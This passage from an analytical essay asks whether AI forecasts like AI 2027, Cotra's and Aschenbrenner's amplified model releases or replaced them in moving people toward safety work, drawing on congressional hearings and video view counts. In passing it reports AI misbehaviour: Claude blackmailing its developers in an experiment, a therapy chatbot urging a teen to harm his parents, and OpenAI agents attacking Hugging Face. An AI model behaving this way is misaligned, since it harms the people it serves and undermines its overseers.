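The dates come first because people can check them against their email and they would expose cases like Jim's. The open question comes before the list so that the list doesn't influence people's answers, and the organisers should shuffle the options for the same reason. Using a model and reading about one should be separate options, because reading about a model is closer to reading a forecast.

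People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, so the fourth answer is the weakest. If the programme kept the career plans that applicants wrote in 2024, the organisers could use BlueDot's method and compare those plans with what each person did next.

AI Futures Project could try the questions at small scale on the people who have played its tabletop exercises.

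## Whether forecasts amplified the releases or stood in for them

Mike had been able to use ChatGPT for more than two years before AI 2027 changed his mind, and almost everyone else who read the scenario had also had access for that long. AI 2027 may have amplified the releases by showing readers where the models they already knew were heading, or it may have stood in for them by persuading readers on its own after the models had left them unmoved. The difference matters because a forecast that only amplifies releases depends on there being an impressive model, while one that stands in for them can bring people into the field at any time.

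### What each answer predicts

Let $R$ measure how impressive the released models are, $F$ how widely a forecast spreads, and $M$ how many people move into safety work. The simplest formula that allows for both answers is

$$M = rR + fF + kRF$$

The forecast contributes $F(f + kR)$. If forecasts only amplify the releases, $f$ is zero, and even a famous forecast moves nobody while the models are unimpressive. If forecasts only stand in for the releases, $k$ is zero, and a forecast with a given reach moves the same number of people whatever the models can do. Forecasts could also do both, in which case $f$ and $k$ are both positive.

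| | If forecasts amplify | If forecasts stand in |
|---|---|---|
| When interest rises | Just after a striking release | Whenever a forecast spreads, even between releases |
| Who responds | People who already follow AI | People who don't use the models, or see little in them |
| What they say moved them | A model and a date together | The forecast, with the models in the background |
| After a disappointing release | Interest falls | Little changes |

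Individual accounts support both readings. ChatGPT hadn't convinced Mike, so for him the scenario stood in for a release. The LessWrong user already followed the subject closely and changed plans partly because of METR's score for Claude Opus 4.6, so in that case a measurement amplified a release.

### Three earlier forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, in September 2020. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take by comparing it with living things. Her smallest estimate, about $10^{24}$ operations, is roughly what a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Her largest, about $10^{41}$, is a guess at the work done by all nervous systems over the course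 of evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford each amount, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

OpenAI had announced GPT-3 a few months earlier. It could write plausible paragraphs, but few people outside the field had tried it. According to *AI 2027*, training GPT-3 took $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about a third of Cotra's smallest estimate and more than 17 orders of magnitude below her largest. Her date therefore depended much more on the cost of computing and the choice of comparison than on GPT-3's abilities.

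Cotra asked readers not to spread the report's main charts on social media, so its small audience was partly her own choice. But the report did reach her employer, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, drew on it in a series of essays the next year. Even so, by its chief executive's own account, Open Philanthropy was still spending too slowly on technical safety in 2024. This fits the view that forecasts amplified the releases, since the forecast reached funders while models were weak and they did not rush to spend. However, the forecast's median was 30 years away, which also gave them no reason to rush.

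Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story like AI 2027, in August 2021, when GPT-3 was still the best-known language model. He foresaw models that reason in steps, heavy use of computing power while a model answers, sweeping chip export controls, and training runs costing $100 million. In an introduction that a user named Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo calls the story his most popular blog post. He had meant to continue it to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, so it gives no date for AGI.

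The only career that Kokotajlo's 2021 post clearly affected was his own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, people noticed how good the post was, and a year later OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team. The article adds that by 2025, someone who missed the publication date could have mistaken the post for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. The AI 2027 website lists the post's successes as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. So the models released after 2021 gave Kokotajlo a track record that helped his next forecast. The formula above leaves this out because it treats the forecast's reach as independent of the releases.

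Leopold Aschenbrenner's roughly 165-page *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. He argued that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4 in four years, and that more computing power and better algorithms would bring another jump of that size by 2027. So he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation, the month before, and it released its first reasoning model three months after the essay.

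The essays had readers far outside the online forums where people discussed the earlier forecasts, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended them on X that September. They also moved a lot of money, though very little of it seems to have gone to safety. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm that bets on the growth of AI, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that it managed more than $1.5 billion. That is over 300 times what AI Futures Project had received by September 2025. The comparison is unfair to the charity, since investors expect their money back and the firm's total includes trading gains. But it shows that someone who believes a short-timeline forecast can act on it by buying shares.

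| Forecast | Date | Best-known model | Form | Evidence that it moved people or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, September 2020 | Median around 2050 | GPT-3 | Technical draft | Informed essays by a funder's leader |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | None for AGI | GPT-3 | Story on a forum | Its author's job at OpenAI |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 2027 "plausible" | GPT-4o | Long essays | A large investment fund |
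| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Story with its own website, later a video | $4.49 million for its authors, a few career changes |

No count of people who entered safety work seems to exist for any of the four.

### What else set AI 2027 apart

The two forecasts published when models were strong spread beyond a small community, unlike the two published when models were weak. We would expect this pattern if forecasts amplified the releases, but the forecasts differed in other ways that could also explain it.

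Several of those differences can't explain AI 2027's success by themselves. *What 2026 Looks Like* was also a story. Aschenbrenner had named 2027 ten months earlier, and prompted more investment than career change. All four forecasts were free to read. The US vice president had already read the scenario when the 80,000 Hours video came out in July 2025.

The authors' fame is harder to dismiss. In 2021 Kokotajlo was a little-known forum writer. By 2025 the *New York Times* had covered his break with OpenAI, and Scott Alexander was promoting the scenario on his widely read blog. Some of that fame also came from the releases, which built Kokotajlo's track record as a forecaster, but much of it came from his public quarrel with OpenAI.

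Presentation also made a difference. Austin Chen of Manifund saw an early version of AI 2027 and was a bit unimpressed, because he thought too many people had worked on the writing and the site. He found the published version polished. When Chana and Aric, the producer and host of the video programme, announced it, a commenter wrote that the video had moved them more than reading the scenario had. In both cases the forecast was essentially the same and only the presentation had improved. Two comments are thin evidence, but they suggest that some of AI 2027's effect did not depend on the models of the time.

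The forecasts also pointed their readers in different directions. *AI 2027* states that it isn't a recommendation, but Alexander drew one from it in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He wrote that if events moved as fast as in the scenario, there would be no time for a grassroots campaign or even legislation, and safety would depend on people inside the AI companies. He was tempted to urge safety-minded people to join those companies as fast as possible, though he warned readers to check this with experts before acting on it. Someone who followed his reasoning might have taken a job that McAleese's lists would miss.

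### The vice president's reading

JD Vance may be the most powerful person known to have read AI 2027. Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, questioned Kokotajlo about the scenario in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later he published *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview recorded in Rome in which he asked the vice president about Kokotajlo's predictions of doom.

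Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast. He expected AI to make most workers more productive instead of replacing them, as cash machines had done for bank tellers. He agreed with Douthat that this implied a relatively slow pace of change. He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots and the possibility that cybersecurity would soon cease to exist. Asked whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not.

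Vance had therefore read the scenario within seven weeks of its publication and still didn't believe the pace it predicted. His worry about chatbots concerned products that teenagers were already using. The scenario includes AI systems that are good at hacking and a race with China, but he didn't say he had taken either concern from it, and politicians in Washington had talked about the race for years. At most, the scenario led him to treat a pause as a serious question. If forecasts could easily stand in for releases, a senior politician who had read one should have been more convinced than he was.

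### Congress before and after the incidents

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, which covers competition with China, held a hearing on AI (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with the examples of a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and DeepSeek. He played a clip from *The Matrix* to explain AGI. He didn't mention AI 2027, but he cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, and he announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values.

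The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes lawmakers asking about AI systems escaping human control, automated AI research and an experiment in which Claude had blackmailed its developers. None of the remarks it quotes mentions AI 2027. The scenario could still have had some indirect influence, because automated AI research drives its plot and one of the witnesses was Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom AI Futures Project lists among those who welcomed it. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, spoke of a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might arrive sooner than anyone was ready for, which is a short-timeline forecast shared across the industry.

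The hearing suggests that politicians need a substitute for a product when they discuss a danger they have not seen in one. Krishnamoorthi used a film from 1999. That same week, Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, so the new concern had not yet changed much.

AI Futures Project also tried to reach officials directly. By spring 2025 it had run about 30 tabletop exercises. It planned several in Washington that May and hoped to reach hundreds of people there during the year. Its later total implies only about five more exercises, with room for at most 70 people in total.

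AI Futures Project didn't expect frightening AI to rouse the public. After the scenario came out, it stood by its prediction that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, partly because the scariest abilities would stay secret. It was no more hopeful about politicians when it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

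OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same week, and in September Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act with urgency. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI and attributed the surge to Coxon's post. A policy adviser quoted there called it the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That can't be literally true, since a former OpenAI researcher had testified to the Senate in 2024, so it was more likely the first time they had listened.

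Senators then invited forecasters to speak. Cotra was one of three speakers Senator Bernie Sanders chose for a private briefing on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Two weeks later Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee whose chairman, Josh Hawley, was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. In his testimony (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he said that about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack, and that AI companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger if they automated AI research. He put the chance that they would do so by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

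This is the simplest form of amplification. Kokotajlo took an event that had already alarmed his audience and explained what might come next. He had been making much the same argument to politicians for over a year, but by September events had changed. The case is not entirely clear-cut, because Coxon's post was itself a forecast with a deadline, and few senators can have judged the models for themselves.

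The government did almost nothing in response to the alarm that month, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, he said he wasn't. Together, incidents and forecasts had put AI on Congress's agenda but had not produced a law or a budget.

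### Viewers new to the subject

If AI 2027 stood in for releases anywhere, it was probably among viewers of the 80,000 Hours video, which was meant for the broader public as well as for people considering a career change. According to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, these viewers were much less likely than the website's readers to belong to the organisation's target audience, but more likely to be people it would not otherwise have reached.

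Anyone who streamed a half-hour YouTube video in July 2025 had almost certainly heard of ChatGPT, and many had used it, even if the argument was new to them. The video could therefore stand in for the releases only by convincing viewers whom the releases had not.

The view counts allow a rough test of timing. If forecasts mostly amplify releases, people should have returned to the video when a striking model came out. After its first month, the video gained about 1.5 million views a month until December. *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026), posted on 10 March, reported that the earlier video had recently passed 10 million views. That is about 1.1 million more than in December, or less than 400,000 a month over roughly three months. This period began soon after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and included the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

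The video's audience shrank over time and did not visibly grow around the releases. This is mild evidence that the forecasts did not amplify the releases among the general public, who may never have noticed either model. But most videos lose viewers after launch, and averages over several months could hide a brief rise.

Many people probably learned of the scenario from someone who already followed AI. Manuel asked forum members to share it, especially with sceptics and people new to AGI risk. A donor to AI Futures Project wrote that having the scenario to show friends, family and colleagues made it much easier to be concrete. A forecast that spreads this way can amplify the effect of releases on the sender and stand in for releases for the recipient. Because senders comment on forums and funding pages and recipients mostly leave no trace, the written record will tend to make amplification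 look more common than it is.

### Why four cases can't prove either answer

Two of the four forecasts came out when models were strong, and those two had the large audiences. If audience size had nothing to do with the models, this pattern would still have a one-in-six chance of appearing, since there are six ways to choose two forecasts out of four. Many other things grew between 2020 and 2025, including the number of people interested in AI, the forecasters' fame and the effort spent on presentation. Each of these fits the four cases as well as model strength does.

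In the formula, $R$ and $F$ rose together. Few people saw Cotra's report, so it would have moved few people whether forecasts amplified the releases or stood in for them. AI 2027 could have moved many in either case because many people saw it. To tell which is true, we would need a famous forecast from a time of weak models, or an obscure one that moved people in a time of strong models.

Hindsight can also distort the labels. GPT-3 looks weak now, but in 2020 it greatly impressed specialists, who were the people reading Cotra and Kokotajlo. Their forecasts could be seen as failures that came too early, or as successes with the only audience that had noticed a striking release. Both descriptions support amplification, so the cases were never a severe test of it.

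Finally, people chose these four forecasts because they remembered them. A fair sample would include forecasts that came out at the same time as AI 2027 and had little effect. One comes from FutureSearch, whose forecasters studied the scenario's timelines model before publication, built their own version and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. They had access to the same AI models and used similar methods, but their forecast had a later date and no story, and it attracted far less attention. A year later, one of them wrote that the scenario had seemed far-fetched at the time but that many of its predictions now looked "scarily close" to reality.

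The updates that AI Futures Project has published since would make a better comparison. They have the same authors and format, their forecast dates have moved both later and earlier, and only some came soon after a striking model release. If readership and requests for exercises rose only after those releases, that would be evidence that the forecasts amplified them. The comparison would still cover only a period of strong models. The most informative case would be a famous forecast published when the best models were at GPT-3's level, which can no longer be observed.
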